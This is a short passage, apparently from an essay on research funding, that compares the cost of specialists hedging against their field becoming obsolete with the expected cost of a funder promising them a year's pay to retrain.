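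A funder may be able to provide that reassurance more cheaply. Suppose it employs ten specialists for five years at $150,000 a year each, and there is a 20% chance that their speciality will become obsolete. If they all hedge and lose a tenth of their output, the funder loses $750,000 worth of work. Promising each of them a year's pay to retrain if the speciality becomes obsolete has an expected cost of $300,000.
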